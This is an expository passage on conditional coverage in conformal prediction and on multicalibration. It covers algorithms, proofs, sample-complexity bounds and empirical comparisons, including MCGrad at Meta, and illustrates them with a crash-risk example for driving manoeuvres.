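Another option is to assume that the distribution of outcomes changes only gradually with x, so that nearby examples are informative about x. Under conditions of this kind, the coverage of Lei and Wasserman's method approaches 1 − α at every state as the data grow, but convergence can be slow. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives an error of order (log n/n)^(s/(2s+d)) for a similar local method, where s measures smoothness and d is the number of features. Ignoring the constant, with s = 1 and a million examples, the error is 0.06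 for two features and 0.39 for ten. Reducing it to 0.06 with ten features would take more than 10^16 examples.

Knowing the form of the relationship can give an even stronger guarantee. In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) use ordinary least squares as an example. If the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normal noise of constant variance, the textbook prediction interval has exactly 95 percent coverage at every x, for any sample size large enough to fit the model. This holds even for states unlike any in the data, because the linear form lets data from some states inform predictions at others, and the interval widens as x becomes more unusual. Engineers can use a physical law in the same way, such as an equation for braking distance that extends their test results to new speeds.

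Each of these guarantees depends on its assumption being true. The additive crash model in the previous section was simple and plausible, but it understated the risk on wet roads with a blocked view. Enough data from that regime would expose the error, but data cannot certify that an assumption is true, because tests fail on the planted case just as predictions do. From 10,000 examples, a test with a 5 percent rate of false alarms can detect a one-in-a-billion spike at most 5.001 percent of the time. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the impossibility results for conditional coverage follow from classical theorems about hypothesis tests. Confidence that there is no spike has to come from outside the sample, for example from physics or from knowledge of how engineers built the system.

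### Good performance without a guarantee

A method can still perform well at nearly every state. In the planted-case proof, an ordinary narrow interval is wrong only in the imaginary world and may have exactly the right coverage at x in the real one, but the method has no guarantee that holds in both. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) stresses that the negative result leaves room for partial and asymptotic conditional validity. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) judges finite-sample results of this weaker kind less satisfying mathematically but possibly very useful in practice. According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), most methods that aim for good coverage at each state either estimate how the distribution of outcomes changes with x or give more weight to examples near x.

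Measuring this performance is hard for the same reason, since estimating coverage at x would take repeated outcomes at x. In *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, Colombo (2026) proposes measuring the variance of coverage across states, estimated from the hits and misses of each state's nearest neighbours. For 95 percent intervals and prediction sets on four standard datasets, the estimates range from 0.007 to 0.015. A true variance of 0.01 would mean that coverage typically differs from its average by about 10 percentage points. But the number of neighbours is only the logarithm of the sample size, about a dozen at most for datasets like these. With five neighbours, chance alone produces a variance of 0.95 × 0.05/5 = 0.0095 even if coverage is exactly 95 percent everywhere. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that coverage varies across states.

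### Weaker targets

Marginal coverage alone limits how widespread poor coverage can be. Colombo shows that if a method misses at most a share α of outcomes overall, its coverage is at least 1 − α/δ on all but a share δ of cases. For a 95 percent method, coverage is at least 50 percent for nine cases in ten. The bound does not limit how poor coverage can be in the remaining tenth, and at δ = 0.05 it falls to zero, so it does not contradict the impossibility theorems. If the variance of coverage were known to be 0.01, a second bound would raise the minimum for nine cases in ten from 50 to 65 percent. However, Colombo acknowledges that nobody can bound the error in estimating coverage at single states from a finite sample without further assumptions.

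Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of the state and control its overall size. If a(x) is the miss rate at x, the target is

(E[a(X)^k])^(1/k) ≤ α.

For k = 1, this condition is marginal coverage. Larger values of k penalise high miss rates more heavily. In the limit of infinite k, the miss rate must be at most α at almost every state, which is impossible to guarantee. For finite k, the share of cases with a miss rate of t or more is at most (α/t)^k. With α = 0.1, at most 50 percent of cases can have a miss rate of 20 percent or more when k = 1, 25 percent when k = 2 and 12.5 percent when k = 3.

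Even k = 2 is hard to achieve at single states, because the square of a(x) is the probability that two independent outcomes at x both fall outside the prediction set, and ordinary data contain only one outcome per state. Lee and Ren therefore replace states with neighbourhoods, or with smoother weightings of nearby cases. They draw neighbourhoods at random, assign two examples to each, and record when both examples lie in the neighbourhood and both are misses. They then choose the smallest prediction sets for which the suitably weighted rate of these double misses is at most α². The guarantee holds for finite samples without assumptions about the distribution, with the share of cases in each neighbourhood estimated from separate data.

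This protects regimes of moderate size without anyone having to list them. If a regime makes up a share w of the neighbourhoods drawn, its average miss rate is at most α/√w. For α = 0.05, this limit is 22 percent in a regime with 5 percent of the neighbourhoods, like the wet roads with a blocked view, whereas marginal coverage would allow every outcome there to be a miss. But if w is below α², here one neighbourhood in 400, the prediction sets can miss every outcome in the regime and still meet the target.

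## What does multicalibration require, and how is it achieved?

Multicalibration means calibration within every regime of an audit class chosen in advance. Limiting the regimes this way avoids the impossibility results for single states. The regimes may overlap, so one manoeuvre can belong to "wet", "night", "near a school" and any combination of the three that the class includes.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent discrimination. It describes a lender whose model learns little about a disadvantaged community and predicts the same low chance of loan repayment for everyone in it. If that prediction equals the community's average repayment rate, the model is calibrated on the community, but its predictions are too low for the members who would repay. Protecting those members requires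 calibration on much narrower groups.

If an auditor looks at the outcomes and finds a group that did better than predicted, the group may have been lucky, or the model may have missed something visible in the data. To separate these cases, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require a model to be calibrated on every sufficiently large group that a rule of limited complexity could have picked out from the recorded features. The rules might be combinations of four features, small decision trees or, at the extreme, all efficient computations.

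With 20 yes/no features, there are 77,520 rules that fix the values of exactly four. If the cases are spread evenly, each rule matches one case in 16, so a sample of 10,000 contains about 625 examples for each rule, even though the sample covers fewer than 1 percent of the exact states. An arbitrary scatter of states, like the sets in the proof by Barber and colleagues, usually can't be captured by a simple rule, because no description of it is much shorter than a list of its members.

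### Definitions with a tolerance

Let C be the audit class, α the tolerance and γ the minimum regime mass, so that every regime S in C has P(S) ≥ γ. The minimum is there because a sample contains too few cases from very rare regimes. A predictor f is α-multiaccurate if

|E[f(X) − Y | X in S]| ≤ α, for every S in C.

This condition allows large errors within a regime, as long as they average out. Suppose every wet-occluded manoeuvre has a crash risk of 20 percent, and a model predicts zero risk for a random half of them and 40 percent for the other half. The average prediction is exactly right, but a verifier with a 5 percent limit on predicted risk will approve half of these manoeuvres.

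Multicalibration rules this out by comparing predictions with outcomes at each predicted value. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if

|E[Y | f(X) = v, X in S] − v| ≤ α, for every S in C and every value v,

after leaving out at most a share α of the cases in each regime. The exception covers level sets too small to measure. In practice, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divide the predictions into bands of width λ and ignore any band that holds less than a share αλ of the regime. There are 1/λ bands, so the ignored ones hold at most a share α in total.

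Roth requires the squared gap between prediction and frequency, averaged over the level sets within a regime S, to be at most α/P(S), where P(S) is the regime's probability. The limit is looser for rare regimes because a sample contains fewer cases from them, but this can leave a rare and dangerous regime almost unprotected. With α = 0.001, the typical gap can be 4.5 percentage points in a regime that covers half of all cases and 14 points in one that covers 5 percent. For a regime with one case in a thousand, the limit is 1, which every predictor satisfies.

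### The algorithm

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues corrects one violation at a time:

1. Start with any predictor, such as a trained model or a forecast of 0.5 for every case.
2. Cross each regime with each level set (or band), and compare the average prediction with the observed frequency of harm among the cases in both.
3. If the two differ by more than α, shift the predictions for those cases so that their average equals the observed frequency.
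4. Repeat until no gap exceeds α.

If this process stops, the predictor is multicalibrated by construction. To see that it must stop, let A be the set of cases in one correction, μ its probability and Δ the frequency of harm in A minus the average prediction there. The correction adds Δ to every prediction in A and changes nothing elsewhere, so the mean squared error falls by

μ · E[(f(X) − Y)² − (f(X) + Δ − Y)² | A] = μ · (2Δ · E[Y − f(X) | A] − Δ²) = μΔ².

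The last step uses E[Y − f(X) | A] = Δ. If the shift pushes a prediction below 0 or above 1, moving it back to 0 or 1, respectively, lowers the error further.

Each correction therefore lowers the mean squared error by at least the mass of the corrected set times the squared gap. If every corrected set has mass at least β, the error falls by more than βα² each time. The error starts at 1 or less and cannot become negative, so the number of corrections is at most 1/(βα²). With bands, β is αλγ. For α = λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 200,000 corrections, though the actual number is usually far smaller.

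The limit does not depend on how many regimes the audit class contains, so even with billions of regimes, the final predictor is the original one plus a bounded list of corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this to prove that a multicalibrated predictor need not be much more complex than the rules that define the regimes, however complicated the true probabilities are.

Corrections can create new predicted values, which split the level sets into ever smaller pieces and slow progress. Roth prevents this by rounding all predictions to a fixed grid.

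The algorithm also has to estimate the frequencies from a sample. Each correction determines which level sets it examines next, so if it keeps reusing the same data, it may start correcting for noise in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore have it submit its current average prediction for each set as a guess. It receives a new estimate only if the guess is clearly wrong, and a little random noise is added to the answers so that no single example can affect them much. This technique comes from differential privacy, a field that studies how to publish statistics without revealing individual records.

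### Three regimes in the driving example

In the driving example, suppose the audit class contains only "all", "wet" and "occluded". Assume that the frequencies are known exactly and that the algorithm corrects every gap, however small. The starting forecast is 0.0245 for every manoeuvre, which is already calibrated on "all". One possible sequence of corrections is:

| Step | Regime | Level set | Manoeuvres corrected | New forecast | Fall in squared error (millionths) |
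|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | 0.0245 | All wet | 0.0725 | 461 |
| 2 | Occluded | 0.0725 | Wet, occluded | 0.20 | 813 |
| 3 | Wet | 0.0725 | Wet, clear | 0.03 | 271 |
| 4 | Occluded | 0.0245 | Dry, occluded | 0.03 | 3 |
| 5 | All | 0.0245 | Dry, clear | 0.01 | 147 |

After five corrections, every forecast equals the true probability.

The algorithm finds the dangerous combination even though nobody listed it. Step 1 gives wet roads their own predicted value, so step 2 isolates occluded manoeuvres on wet roads when it intersects "occluded" with that level set. The proof allows corrections in any order, but Roth's version always makes the correction with the largest mass times squared gap, so it would start with the occluded manoeuvres.

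A tolerance α of one percentage point changes the result slightly. The first three steps are the same, but the gap in step 4 is only 0.55 points and needs no correction. The algorithm then lowers the forecast for all dry manoeuvres to 0.0125. This leaves the forecast for dry-occluded manoeuvres 1.75 points too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.03. It stops with a forecast of 0.0125 for dry roads with a clear view, where the true risk is 0.01.

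### Does accuracy suffer?

Because no correction raises the squared error, a multicalibrated predictor is at least as accurate overall as the one it started from, apart from small losses due to rounding. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove something stronger. Suppose the audit class includes the level sets of the original predictor f, and the algorithm turns f into g. If p is the true probability, then

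E[(f(X) − p(X))²] − E[(g(X) − p(X))²] ≥ E[(f(X) − g(X))²] − (4α + λ).

A large change to the predictions is therefore always a large improvement. Some other fairness requirements, such as equal false-positive rates across groups, can conflict with accuracy.

The result concerns true frequencies, but an algorithm that runs too long on a finite sample will also fit noise. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) report a trade-off between calibration and prediction error, which they control by stopping early.

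The result is also an average over all cases, so predictions in a regime outside the audit class can get worse. Suppose the audit class in the driving example contains only "all" and "wet". The algorithm then stops with forecasts of 0.0725 for wet roads and 0.0125 for dry ones. Overall accuracy improves, but the forecast for dry roads with a blocked view falls from 0.0245 to 0.0125, further below the true risk of 0.03.

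### Multiaccuracy misses the combination

If the algorithm corrects whole regimes, without dividing them by predicted value, it produces a multiaccurate predictor. Each correction adds a constant to the predictions in one regime, and the order of the additions makes no difference unless the algorithm has to cut predictions off at 0 or 1. Roth points out that the result then always has the form

f(x) + Σ_S λ_S · 1[x in S],

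where 1[x in S] is 1 if x belongs to S and 0 otherwise. The repeated search is therefore unnecessary, because ordinary least squares can find all the constants λ_S at once. The fit is exactly multiaccurate: if some regime still had an average gap, adding that gap to its λ_S would lower the squared error, which is impossible at the minimum.

For the regimes "all", "wet" and "occluded", this fit is the additive crash model described earlier, which predicts a 12.1 percent risk for occluded manoeuvres on wet roads instead of 20 percent. Multicalibration does better with the same three regimes because its corrections can depend on the current forecast. Step 2 raised the forecast for occluded manoeuvres on wet roads without changing it for those on dry roads.

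### When multicalibration does not find the true probabilities

The algorithm's success in the driving example depended on the numbers. Suppose instead that the four combinations of surface and view are equally common. Drivers speed when the road is dry and the view is clear, so 5 percent of these manoeuvres end in a crash. They slow down for a single hazard, which cuts the risk to 1 percent, but they cannot cope with a wet road and an occluded view together, so the risk is again 5 percent. The average risk is 3 percent for all manoeuvres, for wet ones and for occluded ones, so a constant forecast of 3 percent is perfectly multicalibrated for these three listed regimes. If the algorithm starts from that forecast, it makes no corrections and underestimates the risk of the combination until somebody adds "wet and occluded" to the list.

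Adding more regimes doesn't necessarily help. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris et al., 2023) points out that a constant forecast of the base rate remains approximately multicalibrated even for a very large number of randomly chosen regimes. Each random regime mixes dangerous and safe cases in about the same proportions as the whole population. Regimes are useful when their risk differs from what the model predicts.

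Globus-Harris and colleagues also found the exact condition under which multicalibration guarantees the true probabilities. They replace regimes with a class H of functions h(x), and require

E[h(X) · (Y − v) | f(X) = v] = 0, for every h in H and every value v.

If h is 1 inside a regime and 0 outside it, this is the usual definition. The next result requires that multiplying any function in H by a constant, or adding a constant to it, gives another function in H. Under this assumption, every predictor that is multicalibrated for H matches the true probabilities if and only if, on every set of cases that has positive probability and on which the true probability varies, some function in H predicts the outcome with lower squared error than the best constant does, even if only slightly.

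The original driving example passes this test because, in any group of its four regimes with differing risks, surface or view alone partly distinguishes the regimes. The example with the speeding drivers fails on the set of all manoeuvres, because neither feature alone gives any information about the risk. Running the test on a real system requires already knowing where the true probability varies, so the test explains when recovery happens but cannot be used to certify that it has.

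### Searching a large audit class

The termination proof limits the number of corrections but not the work needed to find each one. Checking every regime in turn is feasible for 77,520 rules but not for the set of all decision trees of moderate depth. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how a learning algorithm can do the search instead.

Each case where the model predicts v has a residual, Y − v. If the model understates the risk for these cases in some regime, their residuals are positive on average, so membership of the regime is correlated with the residual. Finding a violation therefore means finding a rule that predicts the residuals a little better than chance.

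An algorithm that can do this is a weak agnostic learner. Given thresholds ρ ≥ τ > 0, if some rule in the audit class has a correlation above ρ with the labels, the learner returns a function whose correlation with them is above τ. It is "weak" because τ may be small, and "agnostic" because no rule in the class has to fit the labels well. The function it returns doesn't have to belong to the audit class.

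Even a crude function is enough to make progress. Let h be the function, and let a = E[h(X)(Y − v) | f(X) = v] be the strength of its relationship with the residuals. Changing the prediction from v to v + ηh(x) lowers the mean squared error in the level set by

2ηa − η² · E[h(X)² | f(X) = v].

The error falls most when η = a/E[h(X)² | f(X) = v], and the reduction is then a²/E[h(X)² | f(X) = v]. If h is the indicator of a regime, this reduction equals the regime's share of the level set times the squared gap, as before.

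In the driving example, suppose that after step 1 the learner returns a poor detector of occlusion. Among wet manoeuvres, it flags 80 percent of those with a blocked view and 10 percent of those with a clear one. The correction raises the forecast for the flagged manoeuvres from 7.25 to 15.4 percent. This achieves 45 percent of the reduction in error a perfect detector would have given, and later rounds can reduce the error further.

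Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any algorithm that produces multicalibrated predictors can also be used as a weak agnostic learner, so no other route to multicalibration makes the search easier. The learner fits a multicalibrated predictor to labels between −1 and 1. If some sufficiently large regime in the audit class is correlated with the labels, then either a constant or the sign of the fitted prediction is also correlated with them. Multicalibration and weak agnostic learning are therefore about equally hard, and both are believed to be intractable for some audit classes.

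### Boosting

Most practical multicalibration algorithms use boosting, which combines many weak rules into one accurate predictor. Globus-Harris and colleagues give a particularly simple algorithm of this kind. In each round, the algorithm runs an ordinary regression separately on every level set of the current predictor, replaces the predictions there with the fitted values and rounds them to a grid. It stops when the squared error no longer falls by a meaningful amount.

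This works because if some h in H has a violation of size a on the level set f(X) = v, a function in H can lower the squared error there by at least a²/E[h(X)² | f(X) = v]. So once regression can no longer lower the error on any level set, f is multicalibrated. Conversely, if f is calibrated and some h in H has a squared error lower than f's by a on a level set, h has a violation of at least a/2 there.

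With linear regression on "wet" and "occluded", the driving example takes two rounds. The starting forecast has a single level set, so the first round produces the additive fit, which predicts 12.1 percent for wet-occluded manoeuvres. With a grid step of 0.001, each of the four regimes now has its own predicted value, so the second round fits each regime separately and arrives at the true probabilities. In the speeding-driver example, the first regression returns the constant 3 percent and the algorithm stops. A regression tree that can split on both features could represent the pattern, so the choice of regression method matters as much as the choice of features.

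Ye and Li generalise this approach to other losses and show that several earlier algorithms are special cases. Their algorithm fits an "auditor", such as a ridge regression, a tree or a separate constant for each group, to the current residuals on one part of the data. It uses a second part to select the worst violation and decide when to stop. With enough data and rounds, the predictions converge to the best approximation of the optimal predictor that sums of the auditor's functions can express. The resulting predictor is multicalibrated over all these sums, which can form a much richer class than the functions the auditor fits in one round.

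### Beyond yes/no events

When the outcome is a quantity such as a braking distance, a verifier may need its mean, a high quantile or some measure of spread. Noarov and Roth (2023) show in *The Scope of Multicalibration* that, under mild technical conditions, such a property can be multicalibrated if and only if it is elicitable, meaning that its correct value minimises the expected value of some loss function.

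The mean is elicitable because it minimises expected squared error. The q-quantile, the value that the outcome stays below with probability q, minimises the expected pinball loss. For a forecast t and an outcome y, this loss is

q · (y − t) if y > t, and (1 − q) · (t − y) otherwise.

For the 95th percentile, pinball loss therefore penalizes an underestimate 19 times as much as an overestimate of the same size. The algorithm for quantiles shifts the forecasts in a set until the intended share of outcomes lies below them. The proof that the algorithm terminates still holds when pinball loss replaces squared error, provided the outcomes are not too concentrated around single values.

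Variance is not elicitable, and even a perfect forecast of it can fail a calibration check. Suppose the car ahead always brakes (1) at one junction and never brakes (0) at another. The variance is zero at each junction, so a perfect model predicts zero for both. A calibration check groups the two junctions together because they have the same prediction. If they are equally common, half the outcomes in the group are ones and half are zeros, so their variance is 0.25.

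Pooling two distributions with the same variance can produce a different variance. In contrast, pooling two distributions with the same mean always preserves the mean, and the same is true of quantiles for continuous distributions. Noarov and Roth prove that this preservation is what makes calibration possible. If pooling can change the value, there are simple cases in which even correct predictions are miscalibrated.

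Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a standard measure of extreme losses, has the same problem. At the 90 percent level, it is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. Suppose one manoeuvre always causes £10,000 of damage, and another causes £20,000 one time in 20 and none otherwise. The worst tenth of outcomes averages £10,000 for both. But if the two manoeuvres are equally common, the worst tenth of the pooled outcomes averages £12,500.

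Variance and CVaR can each be multicalibrated jointly with a second quantity. For variance, this is the mean. Among cases with the same mean m, the variance is the average of (Y − m)², so the variance of a pooled group is the average of its members' variances. The two junctions have different means, so a check on both quantities never pools them. For CVaR, the second quantity is the quantile where the worst outcomes begin. In the damage example, the 90 percent quantile is £10,000 for one manoeuvre and zero for the other, so these are not pooled either.

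Noarov and Roth's algorithm for such pairs alternates between the two quantities, correcting each within the level sets of the other. This divides the data more finely. With 20 possible values for each quantity, every regime has up to 400 combinations to check. A verifier that only needs the probability of damage above a fixed limit does not need this finer division, because that probability is the mean of a yes/no event.

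## What does multicalibration cost, and does it help in practice?

Multicalibration needs more data than calibration, and searching a large audit class for violations can take impractically long. In published tests, the benefit has ranged from none to large, depending mostly on how good the original model was and how much data was available to correct it.

### How many examples does it take?

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error in a regime S as

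Σ_v |E[1[X in S] · 1[f(X) = v] · (v − Y)]|,

which is the regime's mass times the ECE within it. The multicalibration error is the largest such value in the audit class, and the aim is to keep it below a tolerance ε.

Marginal calibration to within ε takes about ε⁻² examples, because a constant forecast is calibrated once it is within ε of the base rate, and the error of an estimated frequency shrinks as the inverse square root of the sample size. Calibration on a small, fixed number of regimes multiplies the number of examples needed by a constant. For example, three overlapping regimes divide the cases into at most 2³ = 8 cells, and a predictor that gives each cell its observed frequency needs about 8ε⁻² examples. But each further regime can double the number of cells, so 30 regimes could produce about a billion.

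Algorithms that avoid this doubling need a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of regimes. Converted to this measure, the guarantee of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm requires about ε⁻⁷ examples. Methods from 2022 and 2023 lowered this to ε⁻⁴, and a 2025 algorithm lowered it to ε⁻³. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that no method can improve on ε⁻³ in general, apart from logarithmic factors, if the number of regimes is allowed to grow even slowly as ε shrinks. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

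| Requirement or method | Examples | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal calibration, or a fixed handful of regimes | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | ε⁻³ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration, methods of 2022 and 2023 | ε⁻⁴ | 100 million |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | ε⁻⁷ | 100 trillion |

The method that reaches error ε with about ε⁻³ examples goes through the T examples one at a time and forecasts each outcome before seeing it, using K permitted values. Rounding to these values adds an error of about 1/K. Each value is used for about T/K examples, so its observed frequency is off by about √(K/T). The two errors balance when K is about T^(1/3), which makes each about T^(−1/3). With a million examples, that means 100 permitted values, 10,000 examples for each and an error of about 0.01.

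The resulting predictor averages the forecasting rules from all T steps, so it draws its forecast for each case at random from a distribution. A verifier with a 5 percent limit might therefore approve a manoeuvre on one run and reject it on the next. Among the methods compared in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, those that always give the same forecast for the same case need at least ε⁻⁷ examples.

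### Why fewer examples are not enough

The proof of the lower bound uses a case where a multicalibrated predictor has to learn the true probabilities almost exactly. Suppose, for example, that driving speeds fall into m equally common bands, and the crash risk never falls as speed rises. The odd-numbered bands have known risks that go up in equal steps. Each even-numbered band has either the same risk as the band below it or a slightly higher one, by an amount of order 1/m, and the learner has to find out which.

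Calibration alone would allow the same forecast for every band, but the audit class rules this out. The class contains only about log⁴(1/ε) regimes, but weighted sums of them approximate every rule of the form "speed below band r". Because risk rises with speed, any forecast is too high for the bands below some threshold and too low for the bands above it. The regimes can therefore detect errors of opposite sign within a level set. As a result, the average absolute error E|f(X) − p(X)| is at most about log m times the multicalibration error.

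If ε is well below 1/m, the forecasts reveal which even-numbered bands have the higher risk. Distinguishing two probabilities that differ by 1/m takes about m² observations per band, and m/2 bands are uncertain, so the learner needs about m³ observations in total. With m close to 1/ε, that is about ε⁻³ observations.

The difficulty can arise in ordinary settings, such as when risk rises steadily with one feature. But the bound is for the worst case, and a learner may need far fewer examples when the risk takes only a few distinct values, as in the four-regime driving example.

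Multicalibration needs even more examples when a predictor has to report several related quantities. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) prove that about ε^−(k+2) examples are necessary and sufficient for a sequence of k quantities in which each is defined relative to the ones before it. With ε = 0.01, a quantile with its conditional value at risk needs about 100 million examples (ε⁻⁴), and a mean with its variance and skewness needs about 10 billion (ε⁻⁵).

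The exponent comes from the number of possible predictions. With about 1/ε values for each of the k quantities, there are ε^−k combinations, and each needs about ε⁻² observations. Adding regimes requires far fewer extra observations than adding quantities, because the number of regimes adds only a term of order ε⁻² log |C| to the sample size, where |C| is the size of the audit class.

### Rare regimes

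This measure weights errors by mass, so to keep the error below α in a regime of mass γ, ε must be at most γα. If the regime holds one case in a thousand and the tolerance is five percentage points, ε must be at most 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. The ε⁻³ rate then gives 8 trillion examples. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each recording one manoeuvre a second, would take 25 years to collect them.

Far fewer examples are enough if the regime is listed in advance and only a single forecast for it has to match the true frequency. The number is about 1/(γα²) = 400,000, which the same fleet would collect in 40 seconds. Around 400 of those examples fall in the regime, and a frequency estimated from 400 cases has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

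The general theorem's guarantee requires 8 trillion examples. The lower-bound proof doesn't show that a rare regime requires so many, because the regimes in the proof come in complementary pairs and so cover half of all cases on average. If the whole staircase of speed bands lay inside the rare regime, the learner would need about α⁻³ = 8,000 cases from that regime, or 8 million examples overall. Training separately on the regime's cases would match this number, up to logarithmic factors. Knowing which rare regime matters can therefore cut the number of examples needed for the guarantee by a factor of a million, even if the model must also be multicalibrated over many smaller regimes inside it.

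### The cost of searching

The data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of regimes, but a direct search has to check every regime. With 40 yes/no features, a rule defining a regime can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which gives 3⁴⁰, or about 12 quintillion, possible rules. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 44, but a computer checking a billion rules a second would take about 385 years to go through them once.

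A better search algorithm can't always avoid this, because multicalibration is about as hard as weak agnostic learning. For half-spaces, computer scientists believe that no efficient weak agnostic learner works on every distribution. If they are right, no efficient algorithm can guarantee multicalibration over all half-spaces on every distribution.

This doesn't rule out good results on particular data or a guarantee for a short list of regimes. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, point out that agnostic learners are hard to obtain in theory but usually easy to build in practice with ordinary training. However, a violation may exist even when such a learner finds none.

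A relaxation called low-degree multicalibration reduces the number of checks within each regime. Instead of examining every level set, it requires that

|E[1[X in S] · f(X)^j · (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α, for every regime S and every j from 0 to k − 1.

With k = 1, this is multiaccuracy, apart from the weighting by mass. With k = 2, the errors also must not rise or fall steadily with the forecast. The earlier model, which predicts zero risk for half of the wet-occluded manoeuvres and 40 percent for the rest, passes for k = 1. The j = 1 condition, which k = 2 adds, reveals the fault, because the average of the forecast times the error within the regime is 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.04.

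Some miscalibration still goes undetected. If a model forecasts 10, 20 and 30 percent equally often, and the true frequencies are 15, 10 and 35 percent, the average error and the average of the error multiplied by the forecast are both zero.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) note in *MCGRAD* that restricting the weights to low-degree polynomials can reduce computation. For a predictor with 20 values, k = 2 replaces 20 checks per regime with two, each using all of the regime's data. But even k = 1 still requires a search over the regimes.

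### Does it improve a well-trained model?

The main tests of multicalibration on real models define groups by personal characteristics, the content of texts and images, or the topic of a question. None of the three studies described below tests calibration under physical hazards such as wet roads or blocked views.

Hansen and colleagues carried out the first broad comparison of multicalibration algorithms with the trained model alone and with standard recalibration methods that ignore groups. One such method is isotonic regression, which refits the model's outputs with a rising step function. They used five tabular datasets on subjects such as income, credit and medical visits, along with two text datasets and two image datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "married, over 60" or comments that mention a religion, each making up more than 0.5 percent of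 the data. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times.

The main measure was the largest calibration error in any group, using a smoothed version of ECE. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. MEPS is a survey of medical spending with about 11,000 records, and Civil Comments is a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. DistilBERT and ResNet-56 are neural networks.

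| Model and data | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, MEPS | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| Naive Bayes, MEPS | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| DistilBERT, Civil Comments | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 9.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

On tabular data, multicalibration helped little when models were already well calibrated. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, it reduced the worst-group error by at most one percentage point on three of the five datasets and made no significant difference on MEPS. On the fifth, a set of mortgage applications, it reduced the error by 3 to 7 points. It helped poorly calibrated models such as naive Bayes more, but isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much.

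The gains on images and text were larger. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. For a network that detects cancer in tissue samples, the error fell from 7 points to 2. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six experiments, and it did better than multicalibration for DistilBERT.

One likely reason for the small gains is that training had already removed most of the violations. Correcting miscalibration in a regime lowers the squared error, so a flexible model trained to minimise its loss will tend to make the correction itself if the features reveal the regime. This applies less to rare hazards, because they add so little to the average loss. Chance also makes calibration hard to judge in small groups. A group with 0.5 percent of the MEPS records would contain about 55 people, where the observed frequency of an event with a 17 percent probability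 typically differs from that probability by about four percentage points.

Multicalibration also uses data that could have trained the model. On the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues obtained the lowest worst-group error for neural networks by holding out 40 percent of the training data for the correction, but the highest accuracy by holding out 10 percent. Accuracy was about two points lower with 40 percent held out. On MEPS, the original algorithm's results were identical for all six types of model, with an accuracy of 83.5 percent compared with 86.4 for the uncorrected neural network. The best setting there may have used all the data for correction and none for training.

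Using the same data for both purposes avoids this trade-off but often fails. A neural network can fit its training data so closely that it leaves no violations to correct, even though violations appear in new data. On a credit dataset, reusing the data increased the worst-group error of many corrected models by 5 to 10 points. The algorithms also needed careful tuning. Across 30 experiments on tabular data, a newer algorithm needed at least 15 settings to reach its best results, and trying the settings on 100,000 examples took one to two hours.

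### Multicalibration at Meta

Tax and colleagues designed MCGrad to avoid the tuning and the need to list groups, so users specify only features. The algorithm fits boosted decision trees to the outcomes, with the model's current prediction as an additional input. A tree can therefore split on both the features and the prediction, which isolates cases in one regime that have similar predictions. The algorithm repeats this with the corrected predictions until the loss on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't lower that loss, it returns the original model.

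They compared the methods on 11 public datasets, with logistic regression as the model to correct. They measured the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration in the worst group. Over a large set of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced it by 56 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for isotonic regression and 1 percent for the original algorithm. On the small sets of groups that Hansen and colleagues had defined, the reductions were 54, 16 and 36 percent, respectively. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm.

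Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict the earlier findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy. The choice of starting model explains at least part of the difference. Logistic regression can't represent most interactions between features, so boosted trees can improve on it simply by being a better model, and MCGrad lowered the log loss by 10 percent on average. On the two smallest datasets, MEPS and the credit data, it reduced the evidence of miscalibration by only 3 and 4 percent, which fits the small gains that Hansen and colleagues found on those datasets.

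The production results are harder to explain this way, because many of Meta's models were already strong. In live trials, MCGrad beat Platt scaling, which refits all outputs with a single S-shaped curve, on 24 of 27 models, all of them boosted trees. On a second platform, it improved log loss for 89 percent of 120 models and ECE for 86 percent, with a median ECE reduction of 54 percent. But these figures are averages over all cases, so they don't measure how calibration changed within particular groups.

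In a second round with 65 models, ECE rose by at least 26 percent for a tenth of them. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the problems to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from different populations. They warn that the safeguards against harm may fail when the data change after training.

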